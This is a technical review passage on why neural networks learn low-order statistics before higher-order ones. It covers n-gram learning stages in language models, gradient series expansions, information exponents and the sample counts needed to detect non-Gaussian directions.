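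Rende and colleagues generated synthetic sequences of 20 tokens, using a vocabulary of ten and only fourth-order interactions. They then trained a three-layer factored-attention model on these sequences. The loss plateaued at the lowest value a second-order model could reach, then at the lowest value a third-order model could reach, before falling further. The third layer's weights changed first, followed by those of the second layer and then the first.

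The researchers explain this with a two-layer version that predicts a number. Connections that skip the first layer carry the input straight to the last one, so the last layer can learn pairwise relations by itself. If all weights start at zero, the gradient for the first layer is zero, while the last layer starts to learn. On Gaussian data, the first layer cannot improve the prediction. When the data have third-order correlations, a small first-layer weight can grow, and the network then starts to use those correlations.

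### A direct path for short patterns

A similar argument applies to standard language models. In a transformer, every position has a running vector that starts as the embedding of its token. Each layer adds something to this vector, and an output layer converts the result into a score for every possible next token. If the layers contribute nothing, the score for token v after token u is

score(v | u) = bᵥ + wᵥ · eᵤ,

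where bᵥ is an output bias, eᵤ is the embedding of u and wᵥ is the output vector of v. The bias alone can represent token frequencies, with bᵥ = log p(v). The products wᵥ · eᵤ can represent pair frequencies, as far as vectors of limited length can reproduce a table with one entry per pair. Anything about earlier tokens has to arrive through attention.

For the usual loss, the gradient for bᵥ is the average probability that the model gives to v minus the actual frequency of v. Every token in the batch contributes to it. The gradient for the score of v after u is

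p(u) × [ predicted p(v | u) − actual p(v | u) ],

so it is small when u is rare. Single-token frequencies should therefore come first and pairs second. Longer patterns should come last, because attention must first learn where to look.

There is good evidence for the first stage, in which models learn token frequencies. *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020) describes the output biases in conventional models as roughly capturing log-frequency. Meister and colleagues set the bias to these values before training and found that translation models learned more efficiently. A model without a separate bias can achieve the same effect with a constant component in its final vector. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that a single direction encodes token frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, this direction was absent at the start of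 training and present within a few thousand steps.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers the later stages in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The model learned pair statistics first. It then began to use token positions and learned common longer n-grams, and after that it formed the attention circuit that continues repeated sequences. Like the direct-path account, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) attributes the early learning of pair statistics to the current token's embedding, which carries a strong signal early in training, while the output of the attention layers is mostly noise.

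Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for where trained models store pair frequencies. They froze each model's weights and searched for a small subset that reproduces pair predictions when all other weights, except the embeddings and output vectors, are set to zero. They found such subsets in Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters. About 10 million weights are enough to come close to the best match, whatever the model's size. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17 per cent of the weights give predictions that correlate at 0.959 with true pair predictions. Most of the weights in these subsets are in the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

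They also tested the literal direct path, from embedding to output with nothing in between:

| Model | Embeddings and output vectors alone | With a fitted linear map between them | With the best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

The entries are correlations with pair predictions. In finished models, then, the literal path holds only part of the pair statistics, and the first feed-forward layer supplies much of the rest. The literal path could still have held more of them early in training. A broader version of the account also remains possible, because the first feed-forward layer can use the current token without attention.

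The search method can find subsets that the model itself may not use. In a randomly initialised Pythia 1B it reached a correlation of 0.896, and 0.986 after Chang and Bergen inserted the trained embeddings. Removing weights gives better evidence of what the models use. Without the subnetwork they produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, while removing a random subset of the same size had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork also matched pair frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions did. Models evidently keep improving their pair statistics while their overall predictions come to depend on longer contexts.

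The direct path is a weaker explanation for BERT, which sees a mask symbol at the position it has to predict. The path from that position's embedding therefore carries no information about neighbouring words, and pair statistics must reach the prediction through attention. In their word-acquisition study, Chang and Bergen nevertheless found the same progression from single tokens towards pairs in BERT. The explanation fits Mamba, RWKV and the LSTMs better, since the most recent token is also the easiest to use in those designs. The account does not explain the order in which models learn triples, quadruples and 5-grams, because attention can reach any earlier position. It also does not apply to image classifiers. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text is the largest factor in the order of learning.

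### Frequency and distance

Short n-grams are also more common than long ones. Every occurrence of a triple contains two adjacent pairs, so no triple can be more frequent than the pairs inside it. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, in which case they would tend to learn pairs before triples. Frequency does matter among n-grams of the same order. In the word-acquisition study, Chang and Bergen recorded when the predictability of each of 611 words had risen halfway from chance to its highest level. Log-frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in this time, compared with 1 per cent of the variation in the age at which children learn words.

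The timing of the phases does not fit the simplest frequency explanation, in which a model learns a pattern once it has seen enough examples. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, which was trained on about two million. The number of tokens seen did not predict the timing better than the number of steps. This is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because the training texts and settings also differed. None of these experiments compared pairs and triples that occur equally often.

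Distance is the other confound, because n-grams with larger n also span more text. Rende and colleagues cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues in which transformers trained on artificial grammars learned correlations over longer distances as the training set grew. The clones used by Rende and colleagues separate order from distance better than n-grams do, since even the lowest-order clone can link tokens that are far apart.

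The similarity measure of Michaelov and colleagues compares a word with the average of the words before it, however far back they are, so it depends on loose associations between pairs of words rather than on exact sequences. It correlated with the models' predictions after the first 10 to 100 steps, and its effect remained when the researchers controlled for single-token and 5-gram probability. Some information from distant words therefore seems to become useful early in training if it does not depend on their exact order.

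## Theory of the first updates: why the gradient starts with means and covariances

The direct-path account applies only to models that predict tokens. A more general theory expands the gradient as a power series, which approximates it well while the network's outputs are small. The first terms of the series contain only means and covariances. Higher-order moments appear in later terms, multiplied by higher powers of the weights, so they have little effect until the weights have grown.

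### The perceptron, term by term

Refinetti and colleagues derived this for the perceptron that they trained on two rectangles. The neuron outputs σ(λ), where λ = w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs and σ is an S-shaped curve. The labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and the inputs average zero overall, so the class means are μ and −μ. Training reduces the average of (σ(λ) − y)². Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the weights follow

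dw/dt = η E[ (y − σ(λ)) σ′(λ) x ].

The published equation has the opposite sign, evidently a slip, since the weights would then climb the loss. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to λ − λ³/3 for small λ, the equation becomes

dw/dt = η ( E[yx] − E[λx] − E[yλ²x] + (4/3) E[λ³x] + … ).

Each factor of λ comes with one factor of w and one of x, so the λᵏ term contains k factors of w and moments of order k + 1.

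The zeroth-order term, E[yx], equals μ, half the difference between the class means. It pushes the weights in the same direction throughout training, and by itself it would make them grow without limit.

The first-order term restrains this growth. It equals −Cw, where C = E[xxᵀ] is the matrix of second moments for both classes together. These moments ignore the labels, so it is not obvious how they could help to separate the classes. But C is the sum of W, the covariance within a class, and μμᵀ, which comes from the distance between the classes. With only the first two terms, the weights stop changing when

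(W + μμᵀ)w = μ.

Since μμᵀw is a multiple of μ, Ww is too, so w points along W⁻¹μ. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot.

Suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each class is Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and 9. The means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is much noisier. A weight vector w classifies a fraction Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀWw)) of inputs correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The direction of the mean difference, (1, 1), gives Φ(0.63), or about 74 per cent. Fisher's direction, (1, 1/9), gives Φ(1.05), or about 85 per cent. If the weights start at zero and follow the first two terms, they turn from one direction to the other:

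| Time, in units of 1/η | Second weight divided by first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 1.00 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Limit | 0.11 | 85% |

The covariance is in the equation from the start, but the term Cw is negligible until w has grown. This stage does not depend on the S-shaped curve, and ordinary least-squares regression trained by gradient descent behaves the same way.

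The weights approach their limit along each principal direction of C at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. In photographs, these variances differ greatly. Batterman and Woodward cite measurements of woodland scenes in which the power of the brightness waves is roughly proportional to the inverse square of their frequency. A neuron trained on such images would take much longer to adjust to the fine waves than to the coarse ones, and it might begin to respond to higher-order statistics before it had fully adjusted to the covariance.

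### Where higher orders enter

The second-order term, −E[yλ²x], contains third-order moments, but in the rectangle task it adds no new statistical information. The third moments of the two classes differ, but the means and shared covariance fully determine the difference, because both rectangles are symmetric about their centres. The term consists entirely of multiples of μ and Ww, so Fisher's direction still satisfies the resting condition. Batterman and Woodward, who restate the derivation, say that the term contributes nothing because the third moment is zero by symmetry, but this moment is zero only when the classes are pooled. If the classes were skewed differently, third-order cumulants could enter here.

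The third-order term, E[λ³x], contains fourth-order moments. Parts of these again come from μ and W and do not change the direction. The rest is K, the fourth cumulant within each class, and the resting condition becomes

c₁μ = c₂Ww + c₃K(w, w, w),

where K(w, w, w) is the vector that remains after summing three of K's four indices against w. For Gaussian classes K is zero and the neuron stops at Fisher's discriminant. If the classes are slightly non-Gaussian, the solution shifts along W⁻¹K(w₁, w₁, w₁), where w₁ is Fisher's discriminant. Refinetti and colleagues plotted this correction and found that it turns the boundary towards the perfect separator. The correction has to use the cumulant within each class. When they put the raw fourth moment into the formula instead, the result pointed roughly opposite to Fisher's discriminant, and the fourth cumulant of the pooled data simply gave Fisher's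 discriminant again.

The derivation is more reliable about where K enters than about the direction in which it turns the boundary. Refinetti and colleagues set the constants by hand instead of solving for them. For the hyperbolic tangent near zero output, c₃ has the sign that would turn the boundary away from the separator, and this sign can reverse only once the outputs are larger. Their simulation of the full perceptron is better evidence for the direction, because the perceptron did reach the separator.

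They also trained perceptrons on two Gaussian clones of the rectangles, one matching only their means and the other matching both their means and covariances. At first, all the perceptrons had the same test error on the real rectangles. The perceptron trained on the means-only clone then settled at the mean difference, and the one trained on the clone with matching covariances settled at Fisher's discriminant, while the one trained on the real rectangles went on to reach zero error.

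Even at the start of training, the series is not an accurate approximation of this simulation. The initial weights had variance 1, and the researchers divided the weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs, so λ was typically about 1 and its higher powers were not negligible. The stages still appeared in the predicted order. The series is therefore more useful for showing which statistics accompany which powers of the weights than for describing the neuron's exact path.

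### Expanding the loss in the inputs

Belrose and colleagues offer a separate argument, which expands the loss in the inputs rather than the gradient in the weights. For a single input x with mean m, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(m) + (1/2) L″(m) E[(x − m)²] + (1/6) L‴(m) E[(x − m)³] + …

The first-order term is zero because the average deviation from the mean is zero. The mean appears only as the point around which the series is expanded. When the input has several coordinates, the series also contains averages of products of deviations in different coordinates. A classifier needs a separate expansion for each class because the loss depends on the label.

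Belrose and colleagues assume that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so moments shrink as their order rises. The coefficients also shrink factorially, so the first few terms should dominate if the derivatives of the loss are reasonably well behaved at the start of training. Later the derivatives become correlated with the moments they multiply, and the researchers think it natural to suppose that the terms then become important in order. They add that the early terms account for much more of the initial loss, which plausibly makes them a higher priority for gradient descent.

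The weakest step concerns the number of moments, which grows steeply with order. The factorial does not offset this growth, because the coefficient for a product of k different coordinates is 1. A factor of 1/k! appears only if one lists the same product in every possible order, to correct for the repetition. Belrose and colleagues expect the shrinking moments to roughly balance their growing number when the coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

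The argument is more convincing for a single neuron, whose loss depends on the input only through the weighted sum λ. All the moments of order k then combine into one average, E[(λ − E[λ])ᵏ]/k!, multiplied by a derivative of the loss. If λ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, this average is 1/2, 1/8 and 1/48 for k = 2, 4 and 6. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 4.5, 10.1 and 15.2. In both cases the average eventually shrinks, because k! outgrows the moments, but the early terms dominate only if λ varies little. This is much the same condition as in the perceptron derivation.

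Many networks also use ReLU, an activation function for which this series fails. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Away from its corner at zero, every derivative above the first is zero, so a Taylor series reproduces only one of its two straight pieces. Belrose and colleagues point out that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as desired. But softplus, a common smooth substitute, has to bend more sharply to fit the corner more closely, and its series around the bend then converges over a smaller range.

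The expansion makes precise how a network could be insensitive to higher moments at the start of training. Even where the series converges, though, it is still an assumption that the higher-order terms grow in order, with the lowest first. A term's share of the loss does not determine how early the network learns it, because the gradient depends on how steeply the term changes with the weights. A large term that the weights barely affect produces almost no gradient.

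### Nearly linear networks early in training

Refinetti and colleagues say that their perceptron calculation is hard to extend even to two-layer networks. Earlier researchers who studied larger networks had instead asked whether the function a network computes early in training is nearly linear.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. They used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label, the explained part is

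I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The second term is what F still reveals about the label when L is already known. When a network trained to divide the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five first matched the best linear performance, the linear classifier explained 80 per cent of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same information about the labels would have explained 31 per cent. For this task the researchers chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network's predictions, which makes a high figure more likely. They also caution that the network's decision boundary may be far from linear even when a linear classifier agrees with most of its predictions.

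Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer. When gradient descent corrects the output on one example x′, the output on another example x also changes. For small changes in the weights, a function called the neural tangent kernel gives the strength of this effect. The first layer's contribution is

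K(x, x′) = ρ × average over hidden neurons of φ′(u) φ′(u′), with ρ = x·x′/d,

where φ is the activation function, d is the number of inputs, and u and u′ are a neuron's weighted sums for the two examples.

In high dimensions, two typical inputs are almost perpendicular, so ρ is only about 1/√d. With random weights, one can expand the average over neurons in powers of ρ, which gives

K(x, x′) ≈ ζ²ρ + bρ² + …,

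where ζ is the average slope of φ for a standard Gaussian input and b is another constant. The first term is the kernel of a linear model. The second has about the same average size for all pairs of examples, so it acts mainly as a constant, and the remaining terms are too small to matter early on. This argument averages the slope of φ over many inputs instead of taking derivatives at one point, so it also works for ReLU.

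Hu and colleagues proved that the network and a linear model make nearly the same predictions for up to a constant times (d log d)/η steps. If the data vary enough in every direction, the linear model comes close to its optimum in that time. The labels can take any bounded values, and the network needs only slightly more than d hidden neurons, so it can be much narrower than most kernel theories require and can leave the kernel regime later. But each input must be a linear mixture of independent variables with light tails, a condition that photographs don't meet.

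This result bears on input statistics because, under the squared loss, the gradient of a linear model depends only on E[yx], the input means and the second moments, as in the first two terms for the perceptron. A nearly linear function is therefore also limited to low-order statistics under this loss. A linear boundary alone does not impose that limit, as the rectangle task showed.

The exception is when the second layer also trains. The matching model then needs an extra feature that depends on the input vector's length and squared length. The average squared error therefore includes averages of powers of the length up to the fourth, which involve statistics above order 2. This usually makes little difference when input lengths are nearly equal, as the theorem's conditions ensure. It could matter more for photographs, which vary in contrast. Hu and colleagues showed that, for a target that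 depended on the input's length, a linear model without the extra feature followed a ReLU network much less closely than one with it. The extra feature disappears for activation functions such as the error function, an S-shaped curve like the hyperbolic tangent.

In a synthetic task with 50 inputs, a 256-neuron network and its linear counterpart had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps. By then the linear model had finished learning, while the network continued to improve. Two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, also matched a linear model for about 1,000 steps when trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers' theorem for convolutional networks covers only a single, infinitely wide layer with filters wider than about √d, so it does not explain the four-layer result or cover the small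 filters in common use.

### Larger steps and other architectures

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) shows that the first gradient step changes the hidden weights by a nearly rank-one matrix, so all the neurons move mostly along one common direction. That direction aligns with the linear component of the target function.

Whether the first update learns only linear features depends on the step size. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that with a constant step size, the direction added by one update contains information only about the linear component. If the step size grows with the number of samples, one update adds several directions, each corresponding to a polynomial feature. The theory therefore does not predict a linear first stage for every training method.

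Some networks also have an earlier stage, before they use the inputs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) proves that linear networks with bias terms first learn the best constant output. For a classifier, this output reflects how common each class is. For a language model, it is the list of token frequencies, and language models do learn these first.

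*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) applies the expansion to a transformer trained on natural language. The leading term of the gradient gives approximate formulas for the early weights, based on which tokens tend to follow a given token, which are interchangeable, and which occur together at longer range. The first and third are pair statistics, so the leading term can produce an early preference for pairs in text as well. The formulas closely matched the trained weights, even beyond the early stage for which they were derived.

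### When the expansion breaks down

Refinetti and colleagues raise the main objection to this theory themselves. A smooth model is approximately linear in its parameters near its starting weights, then approximately quadratic as the weights move further, and so on. But in networks that learn features, the weights soon move too far for this expansion to hold, and the effects the researchers observed last much longer. They cite the clone from a diffusion model, which they say matches the photographs for almost the entire training, although it matched them for only a small part of the run. The language-model results strengthen the objection, because those models kept moving from shorter to longer n-grams for thousands of steps.

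The expansion therefore most plausibly explains the phase in which Gaussian data can replace real data. That phase lasted about 50 steps for the ResNet18 and about 1,000 for the denoiser of Bardone and colleagues. The expansion does not explain why orders above the covariance should continue to appear one after another, or why the accuracy curves for the GAN and diffusion clones stayed together for so long.

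Refinetti and colleagues also considered whether random starting weights could cause the early preference for low orders. A sum of many pixels with independent random weights is often nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so a fully connected layer's output might initially depend very little on higher-order cumulants. But the preference also appeared in their pretrained ResNet18, whose starting weights were not random.

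The pretrained network is also a problem for the expansion. Its output changes almost linearly for small enough changes in the weights, but its features are already non-linear functions of the pixels. The argument therefore predicts early reliance on low-order statistics of those features, whereas the Gaussian clone reproduced only the means and covariances of the pixels.

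## Theory of signal strength: why higher-order directions need more data

The series expansion explains why higher-order statistics hardly matter at the very start of training, but not how long a network takes to begin using them. Another theory addresses that delay by modelling a single neuron whose weights must turn towards one hidden direction in a d-dimensional space. It compares the gradient's average pull in that direction with the random noise that each example adds.

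### One neuron and one hidden direction

In the simplest version, the input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is y = f(v·x), where v is a hidden vector of length 1. The neuron outputs f(w·x), and training must rotate its weight vector w, also of length 1, to align with v. The overlap α = w·v measures progress. It is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

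A random starting vector w has an overlap of about 1/√d with the direction v. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, and the component along v is no different. This is about 0.1 for d = 100 and about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 coordinates.

To see how strongly the gradient pulls at such a small overlap, one can write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first few are

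He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Each one removes from zᵏ whatever polynomials of lower degree can already reproduce on Gaussian data, much as a cumulant removes what lower-order moments imply. Their most useful property is that

E[ Heⱼ(w·x) Heₖ(v·x) ] = k! αᵏ if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

If cₖ = E[f(z) Heₖ(z)] measures how much of degree k there is in f, the neuron's average squared error is therefore

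constant − 2 ( c₁²α + c₂²α²/2! + c₃²α³/3! + … ).

When α is small, the first non-zero term in the brackets outweighs all the others. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) calls the degree k of this term the information exponent. The pull towards v is the slope of the error with respect to α, so it is proportional to αᵏ⁻¹. At an overlap of α = 0.1, this factor is 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 4.

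Small changes to f can change the exponent. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it equals He₃ + 3He₁, and the second term is linear. Subtracting 3z removes that term and raises the exponent to 3. Ben Arous and colleagues trained a neuron on both functions with the same 3,000-dimensional inputs, and it took far longer to find the direction for z³ − 3z.

In this version of the task, the inputs are Gaussian and have no higher-order cumulants, so k describes how the label depends on the input. The same mathematics applies to input statistics if the task is to separate two classes, one Gaussian in every direction and the other non-Gaussian along v. The average of Heₖ(v·x) over the non-Gaussian class then replaces one of the two factors of cₖ. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is zero for k = 1 and 2, and it equals the kth cumulant for k = 3 and 4. For the fair coin, the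 average of He₄ is 1 − 6 + 3 = −2, which is its fourth cumulant. A direction that differs from Gaussian noise only in this way therefore has information exponent 4, provided the neuron's activation function also has a degree-4 component. That component must have the right sign, or the gradient pushes the weights away from v.

### Counting the samples

The required number of samples follows from two conditions. In online SGD, each step uses a new example. It changes the overlap by about ηαᵏ⁻¹ on average, where η is the step size, and adds a random amount of size about η. (Numerical constants are left out here and below.)

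The signal has to raise the overlap from 1/√d to a value that does not depend on d. If k = 1, the pull is constant, and nη, the number of steps times the step size, must reach about 1. If k = 2, the pull is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially and nη must reach about log d. If k is larger, the overlap stays near its starting value for nearly all the time, because the pull is weakest there, and nη must reach about d^((k−2)/2).

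The noise must not drown this signal. Random contributions from n steps partly cancel and add up to about η√n, which should stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. This limits the step size to 1/√(nd), and combining the two conditions gives

n ≥ d × (nη)².

A weak signal therefore increases the number of samples needed in two ways, because the neuron needs a larger nη and also has to take smaller steps. Substituting the values of nη gives d samples for k = 1, d log² d for k = 2 and dᵏ⁻¹ for larger k.

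| Information exponent | Example of f | Pull at the start, d = 100 | Samples, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | z² | 0.1 | 460 to 2,100 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors. For k = 2, they showed that slightly more than d log² d samples are enough and that fewer than about d log d are not, which is why the table gives a range. The exponential growth contributes one logarithm, which the noise condition squares. The lower-bound proof allows somewhat larger steps, so its bound has only one logarithm. For the absolute-value function, which also has exponent 2, they cite a separate analysis showing that about d log d samples suffice.

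They also proved that the order matters only during the search for the direction. Once the overlap has reached some fixed value, the neuron needs only about d more samples to finish, whatever the exponent. In 3,000 dimensions, neurons that started with an overlap of 0.5 quickly converged to the direction for both z² and z³ − 3z. From a random start, the search used almost all the data. The theory therefore predicts long plateaus in the error, each followed by a fast drop.

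For k of 3 or more, the lower bound of dᵏ⁻¹ samples assumes steps small enough to keep the noise under control. If the steps may be as large as about 1/d, the same argument only rules out success with fewer than about d^(k/2) samples. The proof also assumes that training rescales w to length 1 after every step, which practitioners don't normally do.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, obtained the same rate, up to logarithms, for ordinary SGD without the rescaling. Their result applies to a broad set of predictors, including neural networks, when the target depends on a few directions. They treat the early weights as a random walk because, when the average gradient is close to zero, each update adds an almost random multiple of the latest input. A random walk in d dimensions moves far from its starting point, but its overlap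 with any given direction stays near 1/√d.

### The mixed cumulant model

To compare orders within one task, Bardone and Goldt designed the mixed cumulant model. One class is pure Gaussian noise. An input in the other class has the form

x = a m + b λ u + S( c ν v + z ),

where z is Gaussian noise and m, u and v are fixed directions. The term a m shifts the mean. The variable λ is Gaussian and differs from one input to the next, so it increases the variance along u. The variable ν is a fair coin, which makes the distribution along v non-Gaussian, and the matrix S shrinks that direction until its variance is 1 again. The constants a, b and c set the strengths of the three signals. If λ and ν are independent, only higher-order cumulants reveal v.

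Their theory covers a single neuron and leaves out the shift in the mean. While both overlaps are small, they change approximately as

dα_u/dt = 2A α_u + B α_v

dα_v/dt = B α_u + 4C α_v³ − 2A α_u² α_v,

where A and C are positive and B is zero if λ and ν are independent. In that case, α_u grows exponentially, while α_v has only its own cube to drive it. The easier direction does not help the neuron with the harder one and can even hinder it. Because w has a fixed length, turning towards u takes weight away from v, which is the effect of the last term. A single neuron might never learn v for this reason. Wide networks can learn both directions, presumably because different neurons take up different ones.

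Bardone and Goldt proved that when both signals are present and λ and ν are independent, the covariance direction still needs only about d log² d samples and the cumulant direction still needs at least d³. However, these figures assume different step sizes, and a training run usually uses only one at a time. With the large steps that suit the covariance direction, the analysis breaks down because of noise after about d log² d samples, so the proof rules out learning the cumulant direction v only up to that point. With steps small enough for the d³ bound to apply, the covariance direction is guaranteed to be learned within about d² log d samples. For d = 100, the comparison at this smaller step size is between about 46,000 and a million samples. The covariance direction is still learned first at both step sizes, but the proven gap is smaller than the one between d log² d and d³.

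Bardone and colleagues extended the theory to image generators by analysing a denoiser with one hidden unit, whose output is

−x − σ(w·x) w.

They define a diffusion information exponent as the lowest order k at which the data differ from Gaussian noise and the activation function σ gives the gradient a component of degree k − 1. If σ is linear, the gradient has only a component of degree 1, so the denoiser can learn from the covariance but not from higher-order statistics. For suitable non-linear σ, they prove that learning the covariance direction requires a nearly linear number of samples and learning the fourth-cumulant direction requires at least a cubic number, again with a limit on the step size.

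Rescaling w matters in this setting because, without it, the gradient of the denoiser's loss has an additional term along w. For many activation functions, this term works like weight decay and pulls w towards zero faster than the signal can turn it towards v. Bardone and colleagues proved that both the length of w and its overlap with v can shrink almost to nothing. This happens even with the activation function that could represent the ideal denoiser exactly. A small change to the activation function, such as replacing tanh(z) with tanh(10z)/10, can prevent this.

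In the experiments, a wide two-layer ReLU network trained with Adam also found the hidden direction, although the theory predicts that a single ReLU neuron collapses to zero. But a narrow network trained with Adam stayed stuck at zero. The collapse therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of the one-unit model, which is a reason for caution in applying that model's sample counts to full-sized networks.

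### Methods that need fewer samples

The cubic requirement could come from the task or from the training method. To separate the two, Székely and colleagues asked how many samples any method needs just to detect a hidden non-Gaussian direction when the covariance contains no information about it. With unlimited computing time, a number proportional to d is enough. Methods that run in polynomial time need about d² samples, assuming an unproven but well-tested conjecture about low-degree polynomials. Above d² samples, a simple method can detect the direction by evaluating a suitable fourth-degree polynomial on each sample and comparing the result with a threshold.

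Two-layer networks with 5d hidden neurons also learned the task with about d² samples. With so many neurons, a few start with an unusually large overlap, but the results did not change when the researchers forced every initial overlap down to 1/√d.

Random features did much worse than networks. This method keeps a random hidden layer fixed and trains only the output weights, so it approximates the kernel regime. When the signal was in the covariance, it needed about d² samples, while networks needed about d. When the signal was in the higher cumulants, it did no better than guessing even with d² samples. With that much data, the eigenvalues of the corresponding kernel limit random features to fitting the quadratic part of a target, but these classes first differ at degree 4.

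Székely and colleagues found the same gap in a simple model of images, which they made by passing smooth Gaussian patterns through a saturating function to create sharp edges. Networks had to tell these images from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance. The closer a network was to the kernel regime, the more data it needed, and the network whose weights moved least failed to learn the task from 20,000 examples of only 20 pixels each. A preference for low orders therefore does not require feature learning, but in these tasks networks had to change their features to learn higher orders from a practical amount of data.

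Gradient methods can also reach the d² rate for a fourth-order signal. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random points some distance away. For k = 4, the signal in the original loss is proportional to α⁴. If the random displacement changes the overlap by a Gaussian amount with variance s², the average of the fourth power becomes

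α⁴ + 6s²α² + 3s⁴,

apart from a scaling factor. Its slope contains the term 12s²α, which is proportional to α instead of α³ and so is much larger near a random start. Smoothing weakens the noise even more than the signal. Together, these effects reduce the requirement from dᵏ⁻¹ to d^(k/2). In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 dimensions, the number of samples grew with d at close to the predicted rate.

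Deliberate smoothing may not be necessary. In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) added random noise to gradient descent on a fixed data set and averaged over the whole path of the weights. The weights' overlap with the hidden direction stayed about as small as at a random start throughout, but the average revealed that direction. With a short run of online SGD from there, the method uses about d^(k/2) samples in total. They conjecture that the ordinary noise of small-batch SGD can have the same effect, which Damian and colleagues had also suggested.

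Reusing examples can change the exponent. The first step on an example moves the weights by an amount proportional to its label y. If the next step uses the same example, the neuron's weighted sum already depends on y, so the gradient multiplies y by a non-linear function of y. This has partly the same effect as transforming the labels. For f = He₃, squaring the labels gives a function with a degree-2 component, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial.

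Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network can exploit this. When trained one layer at a time on reused batches, the network learns any such polynomial from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithms. They also trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on He₃. With reused data, it reached a low error from about d samples, whereas online SGD failed even to find the direction from more than d² samples.

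This matters less for the order in which networks learn input statistics. In the mixed cumulant model, the label y has only two values, so any function of it has the form p + qy, and transforming the labels leaves the exponent at 4. A denoiser has no labels to transform. Bardone and Goldt leave open whether reusing examples might help in some other way. But if the conjecture about low-degree polynomials is right, no polynomial-time method can succeed with much fewer than d² samples when the fourth cumulant is the only signal.

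Even d² overestimates how many samples networks need to learn from real images. Bardone and colleagues concede that a rate of d^(k/2) would not fully account for how quickly their U-Net began to do better on photographs than on Gaussian samples. The ResNet18 of Refinetti and colleagues separated from its Gaussian clone after about 6,400 photographs, whereas d² is about 9.4 million for an input dimension of 3,072. Such comparisons are rough, because the theory leaves out constants and photographs vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have pixels, but a gap of more than a thousandfold is hard to dismiss.

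### Correlated signals and staircases

The models discussed so far isolate the higher-order signal. In real data, the same underlying features may affect both the covariance and the higher cumulants. Bardone and colleagues compare u to a broad, slow wave of brightness across an image and v to a small pattern like an edge. If the strength of the wave (λ) helps predict the sign of the edge (ν), then λ and ν are correlated.

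A positive correlation between λ and ν makes B positive in the equations above, which gives α_v a pull proportional to α_u. For d = 100, the initial pull towards v then comes from a term of size 0.1 instead of 0.001. Bardone and Goldt proved that about d log² d samples are then enough to learn both directions. The correlation can be weak, as long as it does not shrink as d grows. Reducing the angle between u and v does not help if λ and ν remain independent.

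The proof requires the two initial overlaps to have the same sign, which happens in half of all random starts. If the signs are opposite, the new term pushes both overlaps towards zero. A wide network probably avoids this problem because some of its neurons start with matching signs, and the researchers did not see it in their wide networks.

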